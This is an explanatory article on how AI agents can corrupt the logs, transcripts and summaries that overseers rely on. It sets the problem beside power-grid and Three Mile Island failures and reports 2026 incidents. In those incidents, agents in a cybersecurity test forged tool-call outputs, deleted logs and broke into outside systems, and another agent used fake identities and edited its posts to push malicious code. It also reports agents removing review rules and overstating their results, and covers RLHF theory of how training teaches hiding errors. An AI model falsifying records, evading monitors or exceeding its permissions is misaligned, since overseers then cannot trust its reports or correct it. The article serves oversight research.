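# When an AI System Mediates What Its Overseers Can Observe

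## How monitoring data travels from an event to an overseer

Oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The overseer is the person or organization that does this, and the monitored system is whatever they watch, such as an AI system or a power plant. Overseers rarely see the monitored system at work, so they infer the state from logs, test results, reports and dashboards. The state is what is actually true in the system or in the world. A measurement is one reading or record that should carry information about the state, and the observation channel is everything between an event and the overseer's view of it.

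Most machines are separate from the channel that carries data about them, so a boiler, for example, cannot alter its pressure gauge. An AI system can often alter the records about itself, because it works on the same computers that store them and writes some of them.

This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can act as well as answer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual design into three parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that carries out actions on a computer, and a control loop that manages the prompts and actions from one step to the next. A tool call is an action the agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending an email. The harness is the software around the model. The transcript is the stored record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.

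People now approve a lot of work that they did not watch being done. Google's chief executive wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites that figure and adds that a human programmer can still explain a strange change a week later, whereas an agent's session ends and leaves only the change and whatever record somebody kept.

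### One failed test, six stages

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a payment program. The agent edits the code and runs forty tests, and one fails because a refund comes out a cent too high. The developer is in a meeting and will look at a dashboard afterwards. Six stages separate the wrong refund from the dashboard.

The first is the event. The test program compares the refund it expected with the refund it got, prints a line about the mismatch, and exits with an error code. The test program writes this output, but the agent can usually reach what lies behind it. If it may edit the test files, it can change the expected refund to match the wrong one and run everything again. The result is a genuine pass, and every later stage will carry it faithfully. (The developer cares whether refunds are right. A test result is already a measurement of that, and not the thing itself.)

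Next, a recorder has to capture the output. Kainan and Hershman describe three ways to attach one: hooks that write down events as the harness emits them, a reader for the transcript the harness already keeps, or a proxy that records model and tool calls as they pass through it. In their format, a tool call leaves two entries with a shared identifier, one with the arguments before the call and one with the result after it, so the failed test appears only in the second. The recorder writes these entries, but if it uses hooks, it sits inside the harness, which Kainan and Hershman count as part of the "blast radius", meaning what the agent can influence. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command can also take activity out of the view of a recorder built into the agent's own application. Their alternative records from outside, at the operating system's core and the network connection,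 and an agent would need administrator rights on the machine to interfere with it.

In the third stage, transport, an uploader copies the log from the developer's machine to a central store without adding anything to it. If the uploader runs under the same user account as the agent, the agent can edit the file before the upload or stop the uploader. Kainan and Hershman want strong implementations to keep session logs out of the agent's reach for reasons like this, but their paper describes the components of such a system and does not report one in operation.

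The company's log registry writes the data to storage, and what the agent can do to it there depends on the agent's credentials. Some keys permit only uploads, while others also permit overwriting and deletion. Kainan and Hershman add a digital signature, so a signed statement fails verification if anyone later edits it. They acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact, and that it does not prevent deletion.

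The records are then condensed, because nobody reads the full output of every session. In one AgentSight trial, software merged 521 recorded events into 37 before a second language model assessed them. In everyday use, the summary is often the agent's own closing message, such as "Fixed the rounding bug, tests pass." The agent can then directly influence what the overseer reads, because it writes the summary.

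The last stage is the display, where whoever builds the dashboard decides what each viewer sees. The agent can change the display only if it has permission to edit the dashboard's code or settings. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing users consequential steps and current state, developers detailed errors, and auditors policy versions and access rights. A failed test may therefore appear on the developer's screen but not the customer's, even if no data has been corrupted. The paper also advises against showing the word "verified" alone. A display should name the validator and state what evidence it used, how separate it is from the actor, and what rule determined when it stopped checking. Without these details, a green badge on the refund fix could mean that another system reran all forty tests or that the agent wrote "verified" itself.

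A later stage cannot make up for a fault in an earlier one. If the recorder misses a failure, even a perfectly secure registry will have no record of it.

### Kinds and causes of corruption

There are three ways to corrupt the record of the failed test. Altering changes a correct entry, for example from "1 failed" to "0 failed". Omitting leaves an entry out, as when the log includes the fifth run, which passed, but not the four before it. Fabricating adds an entry for something that never happened, such as a test run that nobody started. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from a July 2026 incident with OpenAI models.

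Alteration, omission and fabrication call for different checks, and vendors tend to blur them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) analyzes the common claim that a company's logs are "complete and tamper-proof". To test for alteration, an auditor needs the signatures, the chain that links the entries, and a checkpoint held by another party. These don't detect omissions, because an entry that nobody wrote has no signature to check. To test for completeness, the auditor needs to compare the log with a second record that the agent does not write, and even this cannot reveal events missing from both. A false entry can also pass the signature check if it was added before signing. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can show that nobody altered a record without showing what fact the record establishes.

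Monitoring data can end up missing or wrong for three reasons. The first is a fault, such as a program hanging, a disk filling up, or a meter drifting. The second is a side effect of pursuing a goal. An agent short of disk space might delete some large files so that its tests can run, and those files might happen to be last week's logs. An agent told to get the tests passing might remove the failing test because that is the quickest way to do it. Neither case requires an intention to mislead. The third is deliberate deception, where someone or something selects false data because the overseer will believe it. In its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, the US standards agency NIST gives two purposes for sending operators inaccurate information: to disguise unauthorized changes, or to get the operators themselves to do something harmful.

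Any of these causes can produce any of these kinds of corruption, and the corrupted record looks the same whatever the cause. An overseer can't tell from a missing log entry alone why it is missing. But the cause does affect how hard the corruption is to catch. Faults can occur anywhere, and many will contradict some other reading. Side effects are concentrated where they help with the task, which may be exactly where the overseer measures success. A deceiver who knows the check can choose data that passes it.

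### Why a reassuring screen is worse than a blank one

Silent corruption is a change to monitoring data that misleads the overseer without raising an alarm. Industrial security has long distinguished it from loss of data, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry for each. *Loss of View* (2020) describes attacks that leave operators without readings, so that someone has to go to the equipment and deal with it by hand. In the attacks covered by *Manipulation of View* (2020), the readings keep coming while the process may be in a very different state, and operators who trust them may issue commands that cause a catastrophe.

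A display frozen on "normal" can mislead an overseer more than a blank one. Suppose the chance of trouble on a given day is 5%, and the overseer sends someone to look whenever the estimated chance is above 1%. If the screen goes blank for unrelated reasons, the estimate stays at 5% and the overseer sends someone. Suppose instead that the screen reads "normal", and the overseer believes it always does so on good days and on only 1% of days with trouble. By Bayes' rule, the estimate falls to (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95), or about 0.05%, and the overseer sends no one. But if the display has frozen on "normal", its reading carries no information, and the real chance is still 5%, roughly a hundred times the overseer's estimate.

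Blank screens can still be harmful. NIST describes a scenario in which the loss of a grid's microwave link takes a large generator offline and leads to a wide blackout. But a blank screen gives the overseer a reason to check, which a reassuring screen takes away.

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, software faults spread through the control room of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, shortly before a blackout that hit an area of about 50 million people. According to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, staff noticed some of the failures and missed others. Some remote terminals went dead, and a technician who found one phoned the control room. The alarm program had also stalled, but without any notice, and operators kept taking the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. When the servers failed too, the paper charts on the wall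 kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading. The inquiry found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it because its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. When a neighbouring utility reported a line trip, the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because his own tools showed no sign of one. Better information came in by telephone all afternoon, but operators gave more weight to the absence of alarms on their screens.

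### Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a false indication with no adversary behind it is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release rising pressure in the cooling system, both as intended. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

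The control room instruments indicated a closed valve because the valve's light reflected the command to close, not the valve's position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes, and remarks that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". In the terms used above, the state was an open valve and the measurement was "closed". The fault lay at the recorder, which picked up the command instead of the valve's position, and everything downstream of it worked.

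Cooling water escaped as steam while the staff looked for other explanations. They had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. They went by the level in the pressurizer, a tank elsewhere in the system. That level was high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the pressurizer from filling completely. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate. Both steps would have made some sense if the valve had been closed. The core came uncovered, overheated and partly melted.

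The light was only one factor in the accident, which the NRC attributes to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. Many alarms were ringing, but nothing in the control room marked the valve indication as doubtful. After the accident, the NRC's action plan called for reactors to show the position of such valves in the control room. EPRI, the industry's research institute, evaluated a more direct method that uses sensors on the outside of the valve or the pipe to pick up the noise of escaping steam. That noise depends on the flow itself, regardless of the command sent to the valve.

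Agent logs can have the same defect. If a log keeps the entry before each tool call but loses the one after it, it records commands without their results. For example, an overseer could see that the agent started the tests but not whether they passed.

### Why power grids and plants

A power grid operator, like an AI overseer, monitors a system indirectly. The lines run across whole regions, and operators in the control room observe them only through meters. NIST's description of such systems fits the same six stages.

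| Stage | Failed software test | Overloaded power line |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A refund comes out wrong | Current exceeds the line's limit |
| Recorder | Hook, transcript reader or proxy | Meter and substation terminal |
| Transport | Upload to a central store | Telephone line, cable, fibre or radio |
| Storage | Log registry | Control server and archive |
| Summary | Agent's closing message | Estimated state of the grid, alarms |
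| Display | Dashboard | Operator's screen |

Power grid engineers have also spent decades on false readings. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) cites methods dating back to 1970 for removing bad measurements. The early work was designed for faulty meters. Later work assumes an attacker and examines exactly which false readings will pass which test. Researchers in AI oversight have had far less time to work out such answers.

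The comparison with power grids has a weakness, because nobody has a model that predicts an AI agent's transcript the way physics predicts a grid's meter readings. Liu and colleagues write z = h(x) + e, where x is the state of the grid, z is the list of meter readings and e is the measurement error. The function h comes from physics and gives the readings that error-free meters would show for a given state. Grids also have at least as many readings as unknowns, and engineers can use any surplus to check the readings against each other. No law determines what an agent's transcript must contain if the refunds are right, so anyone who borrows the grid engineers' methods has to find another source of redundancy.

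## What AI agents have done to the records kept on them

AI agents have falsified records of their own actions, though only on a small scale in the known cases. The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the case were published on August 26. The first is by OpenAI, and the second is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), presents findings from six days of work on OpenAI's premises.

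### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent is given a vulnerability in a piece of software and has to exploit it to retrieve a string of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

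The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they all installed software from the same internal server, and some of them started leaving messages on it. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

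Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that scoring would include a check of their transcripts, and that any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way would fail. So they aimed to have transcripts that showed a legitimate solution. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, and the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

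### What the agents falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what really happened. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". At least 30 agents had managed this kind of falsification by the end of July 9. More agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts than managed to, and at least a fifth of the agents clearly expressed that wish.

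All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests like this one and easy to spot. They also looked for subtler cases, and for agents that had falsified many entries to pass off a fake solution, but found neither. They add that a subtle case would, by design, be harder to find, so 96 is a minimum. The agents' preparations stayed visible in the transcripts, so a careful reader can look for those.

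These entries were false from the start, so signing the transcripts would not have exposed them. Many agents also wanted to remove existing entries, because they had seen a flag too early and expected the scorer to penalize them for it. Some edited or deleted log files they could access. This did not change the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism wrote them. Wijk and colleagues found no successful edit to those transcripts, though they could not rule one out.

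Most of the transcripts have gaps. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, and a reset could wipe the record of recent activity. Some agents tried to trigger a reset for this purpose, apparently without success, but resets also came in waves that no agent is known to have caused. The transcripts contain ordinary data loss as well as deliberate falsification. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more they could identify the likely agent but not the action, and for one they found no agent. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

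The investigators did not learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries until their third visit, in mid-August, five weeks after the first tests. An earlier automated search for deception had missed the falsification. The investigators had given most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because no human team could have read that much in the time available.

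### Two statements about the same incident

OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls |
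| Material | Reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, supplied by OpenAI |
| Period | Past training runs as well as the incident | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Main limit | The statement gives no count of attempts and does not identify the logs | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure or to the main model |

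Both statements could be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log from the transcripts it gave the investigators. Or OpenAI may mean that no attempt changed a grade or hid anything from a monitor, which is plausible for small tests aimed at a scorer that didn't read transcripts. OpenAI's reviewers may also not have found these 96 cases, since the sentence covers only attempts they observed. But if the monitors read the same transcripts, the statements conflict, because the transcripts contain the false output.

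Someone with access could settle this by comparing the transcript of one of the 96 runs with what the monitor received. Wijk and colleagues could not do this, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit. Until OpenAI says which logs it means, Wijk and colleagues' finding deserves more weight, because it comes with a count and examples. Transcripts can contain false entries even when they are good enough for an outside investigation.

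The investigators' independence was also limited. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected judgment calls during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

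### How the attack came to light

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found its agents were using the software server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

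On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the server offline. An alert the next day led responders to signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response at the time, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

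Nothing in either report suggests that falsified records caused this delay. The warnings were accurate and reached people, who judged them less serious than they were. The FirstEnergy operator who dismissed a neighbour's report of a line trip in 2003 had a screen that showed no alarms, whereas OpenAI's responders had already found the message board.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, locked the agents out on July 13, and disclosed the incident on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving the accounts and permissions attached to its software server. The requests came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nobody connected them with the Hugging Face incident.

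While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, so they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also come across the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. From these matches, the two companies realized on July 20 that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

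So the link rested on records that two organizations had kept for their own purposes. This is encouraging, but it does not clearly show that the records were beyond the agents' reach, because the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems too. According to Axios, they could also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Reading those credentials is far from disabling the tool, but it is a step towards doing so.

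The agents gave no useful warning, though many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. An automated search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but the agent did not try to do so in any of them.

### The UK tests

A few days later, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

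AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

The agent also altered the public record of what it had done. When someone objected to the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It then posted from a second account, which claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, according to part of AISI's technical paper reproduced in a software developer's blog post (Willison, 2026). According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent timed this post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its independent verification, so the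 code appeared to have two separate supporters in the thread.

On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The out-of-scope behaviour had been going on since July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and says such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

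Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this summer's incidents was that the agents "weren't being monitored". His description fits AISI better than OpenAI, whose tools raised alerts in June and again in early July.

The UK figures are weak evidence of how agents behave in general. The 19 actions came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent events. Some prompts were also misconfigured and led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its rules, although agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that the people it was writing to were real.

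### How common this is

Both incidents took place in tests with safeguards turned off. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. That result is about break-ins and may not apply to false records.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, mainly Anthropic's, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent overstepped its task and acted to conceal that or avoid detection. In five, its actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring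 could have caught every case.

METR assembled these 44 cases before the July incident. The finding about erasure may well still hold, since nobody has shown that the July agents erased anything from the logs that mattered. The conclusion about routine monitoring is now less certain, because monitoring transcripts depends on their being accurate, and an agent can make them inaccurate by inserting a false result without erasing anything.

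The catalogue can't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions the 44 cases came from. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own evaluations, in which it had found more than 100 solutions involving cheating. For the rest, it relied on what companies chose to disclose, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that they never reported or never caught.

The best available rates come from a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and the researchers' own work. Agents severely weakened monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions and severely overstated their results in 1.8%. The researchers counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one example, an agent removed the rule that required a human review, merged its code, and put the rule back. In another, a broken tool returned sixteen blank answers to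 questions meant for the user. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to rely on.

These figures cover more than falsified logs. An agent that skipped a mandatory check and openly told the user would still count as weakening monitoring. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened monitoring came from a single user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. But many sessions had no review process to weaken, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than 1.9%.

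A language model did the judging, and a second one challenged each case marked as severe. The researchers designed this procedure to avoid false accusations, so it probably misses some real cases. They also found it hard to detect lies by omission, because that requires checking a whole session to confirm that something was left out.

When the behaviour is rare, even small grading errors can greatly distort the reported rate. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a grader catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sessions. If the true rate is 1%, the grader will report 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.8%, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. If it instead never flags an innocent session but misses half of the true cases, a reported 1.8% means a true rate of 3.6%. The study's figures are therefore best read as "a few percent or less". The same caution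 applies to the finding that one-fifth of July agents showed an interest in tampering, which also depends on automated classification. Grading errors have less effect on METR's catalogue, because the AI grader only ranked cases within tiers of severity.

All these graders judge a session by its transcript, so a convincing false entry would mislead them just as it would mislead a person. Making the graders more accurate would not fix this.

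### Fooling a scorer or fooling a person

Judging by the agents' own reasoning, the July transcripts are more likely evidence that agents cheat on tests than that they deceive the people who oversee them. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent explain why it wanted to change its transcript, the target was the automated scorer. Their searches found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding things from humans, and OpenAI reports much the same. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which anyone with the full transcript could read beside the forged entries. That would be unlikely if they were trying to fool a human investigator.

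Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view of the summer's incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such events. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorized routes when those routes looked useful, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

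The evidence from the agents' reasoning has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues found that the model they used for reading often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. Some July agents did mislead people, or tried to. One submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it routine diagnostics.

Cheating is still the better explanation for the 96 falsified transcripts, but that should not reassure an overseer very much. A person reading one of those transcripts would see the same false output as a scorer would, whoever it was meant for. Overseers also often see only the score, and a score based on false output misleads them too.

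The UK case does not fit easily into either reading. The public software project had no scorer to trick, and the agent lied to the maintainer, whose approval it needed, rather than to AISI. In July the agents believed they needed a scorer's approval, and they worked on the record they expected it to check. Two incidents are weak evidence for a general pattern, but they suggest that an agent targets whichever person or system it must get past to reach its goal. If so, replacing an automated scorer with a human reviewer would make the reviewer the target without removing the incentive to falsify records.

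## Why a system may come to shape what its overseers see

An agent can learn to falsify records without malice if its training rewards doing so. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, a model attempts tasks many times, and software scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score must come from something an evaluator can observe, such as a log, a test result or a finished answer. If changing the log raises the score as much as doing the work, training reinforces both behaviours.

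Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks. The evaluator gives 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure it can see, so the average score is 0.70. The agent then happens to find a way to suppress error messages, and the evaluator mistakes 90% of the hidden failures for successes. The average rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.97, although the agent's work hasn't improved. The agent could also reach 0.97 by eliminating 90% of its failures, but that is probably much harder than suppressing error messages.

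The less often the evaluator catches hidden failures, the larger the penalty must be to deter hiding. If the evaluator catches 10% of hidden failures and deducts c points for each, a hidden failure earns 0.9 − 0.1c points on average, so the system gains on average by hiding failures until c reaches 9. If the evaluator catches half of them, that gain disappears once c reaches 1.

This calculation does not depend on the agent's intentions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives a similar explanation of why agents cover up failed tools when they report to users. Training favours answers that look helpful and complete, while a failed download often appears only as a line of text and carries no penalty. The cover-up can therefore arise "even without any explicit objective to deceive".

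In an early case from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but the raters thought it had a grip, so their approval trained the system, without any malice on its part, to do the wrong thing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists later cases with language models. One model edited a file so that a simulated evaluator would think a checklist was complete, and others led people who lacked time or expertise to overrate their answers and programs.

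### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when a system must come to shape what its overseers see. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person compares two of an agent's attempts at a task and picks the better one. Software infers from many such choices how much the person values each outcome, and trains the agent accordingly. Earlier analyses assumed that the person saw everything the agent did.

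In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater sees only observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. Write G(s) for the true value of a sequence of events s, and O(s) for the log it produces. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater assigns to some sequence s′ after reading that log. The value the rater perceives is an average over that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

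A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J is the average true value a policy produces, and J_obs is the average value it appears to produce. If each state always gives the same observation and there are unlimited comparisons to learn from, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

J and J_obs can differ because the rater overestimates some attempts and underestimates others. With E⁺ for the average overestimate and E⁻ for the average underestimate, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

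- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher, and so is J_obs. The agent looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower, but so is J. The agent corrects an underestimate at a price that is not worth paying, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next.

They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. This follows from the equation, because the selected policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the best one, so it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

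The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install the CUDA software package. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point to the user, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The agent can hide it by redirecting error messages away from the log. The log then shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

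The table shows the calculations for two of the simulated settings. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a log that mentions only the drivers.

| Agent's policy | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
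| Try CUDA, show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the rater. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. A visible failure brings the total to −4, whereas the rater values the ambiguous log at −2. With these payoffs, hiding errors scores higher whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6, so even a fairly sceptical rater would reward it.

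Making the rater more suspicious does not solve the problem. In the second setting, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping produces a log that the rater distrusts, so the agent attempts the CUDA installation anyway, where the rater can see it. This is an example of overjustification. Trust can also cause problems. In another example, a successful package installation leaves no message. A trusting rater assumes that silence means success, and the agent learns to skip the installation.

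The rater in this model never realizes that the agent is hiding errors. Once the agent in the first setting has learned to hide errors, it always attempts CUDA, so whenever a log mentions only the drivers, the agent has hidden a failure. A rater who knew this would value that log at −5, and hiding would appear to be worth 3.0, its true value. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly. They call that case unrealistic, but it suggests that an overseer gains a lot from knowing what the agent tends to do when nobody can see.

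Software could also take the rater's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings, giving the software a correct account of the simulated rater's beliefs. It found the best policy in three settings, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF had found it in none. The software failed in the remaining setting because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how much the rater dislikes the suppression. In a blog post also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agreed with a commenter that "we'd still be doomed" under standard RLHF even if we knew exactly how people value each log.

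### Training language models on the final answer

These examples involve a handful of states and an artificial rater. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on three small language models with four to eight billion parameters. In one task, the models answered factual questions by searching, but could also call a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. Use of the tool rose from under 1% before training to 99.7–100% after it. In 5% to 15% of cases, the models also passed the result off as an ordinary search.

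Results on the paper's other two tasks were mixed, although it describes deception as near 100% in all three. In a role-playing task, the agent had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive. Training raised deception from 88% to 93% in one model but lowered it in the other two, from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%. In a shopping task, all three models used restricted tools less per episode after training. Rewarding only what the evaluator sees can produce near-universal cheating, but it does not make every kind of deception more common.

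Li and colleagues then added a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's full record and can flag deception. A third model, the checker, reviews each flag, and the agent loses reward if the checker confirms it. They prove that honesty is the agent's optimal strategy if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from misleading the evaluator and the checker's errors are small enough.

In the question-answering task, a monitor that kept learning alongside the agent reduced use of the forbidden tool to about 0% in all three models, even when the monitor was smaller than the agent. With a fixed monitor, use of the tool fell at first but then rose again, because some phrasing got past the monitor and training reinforced it. Use ended at 37% in one model and close to 100% in the other two.

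The experiment gives the monitor an accurate record to read, which the investigators of the July incident did not always have.

### When the assistant shares the human's goals

An agent trained on ratings may shape the record because its reward differs from what people want. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether this could still happen if its reward matched what people want.

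In a partially observable assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward. Only the human knows her preferences, and each player sees only part of the world. Emmons and colleagues look for optimal pairs of policies, one for each player, that together give the highest expected reward.

An action is observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, for example by deleting lines from a log.

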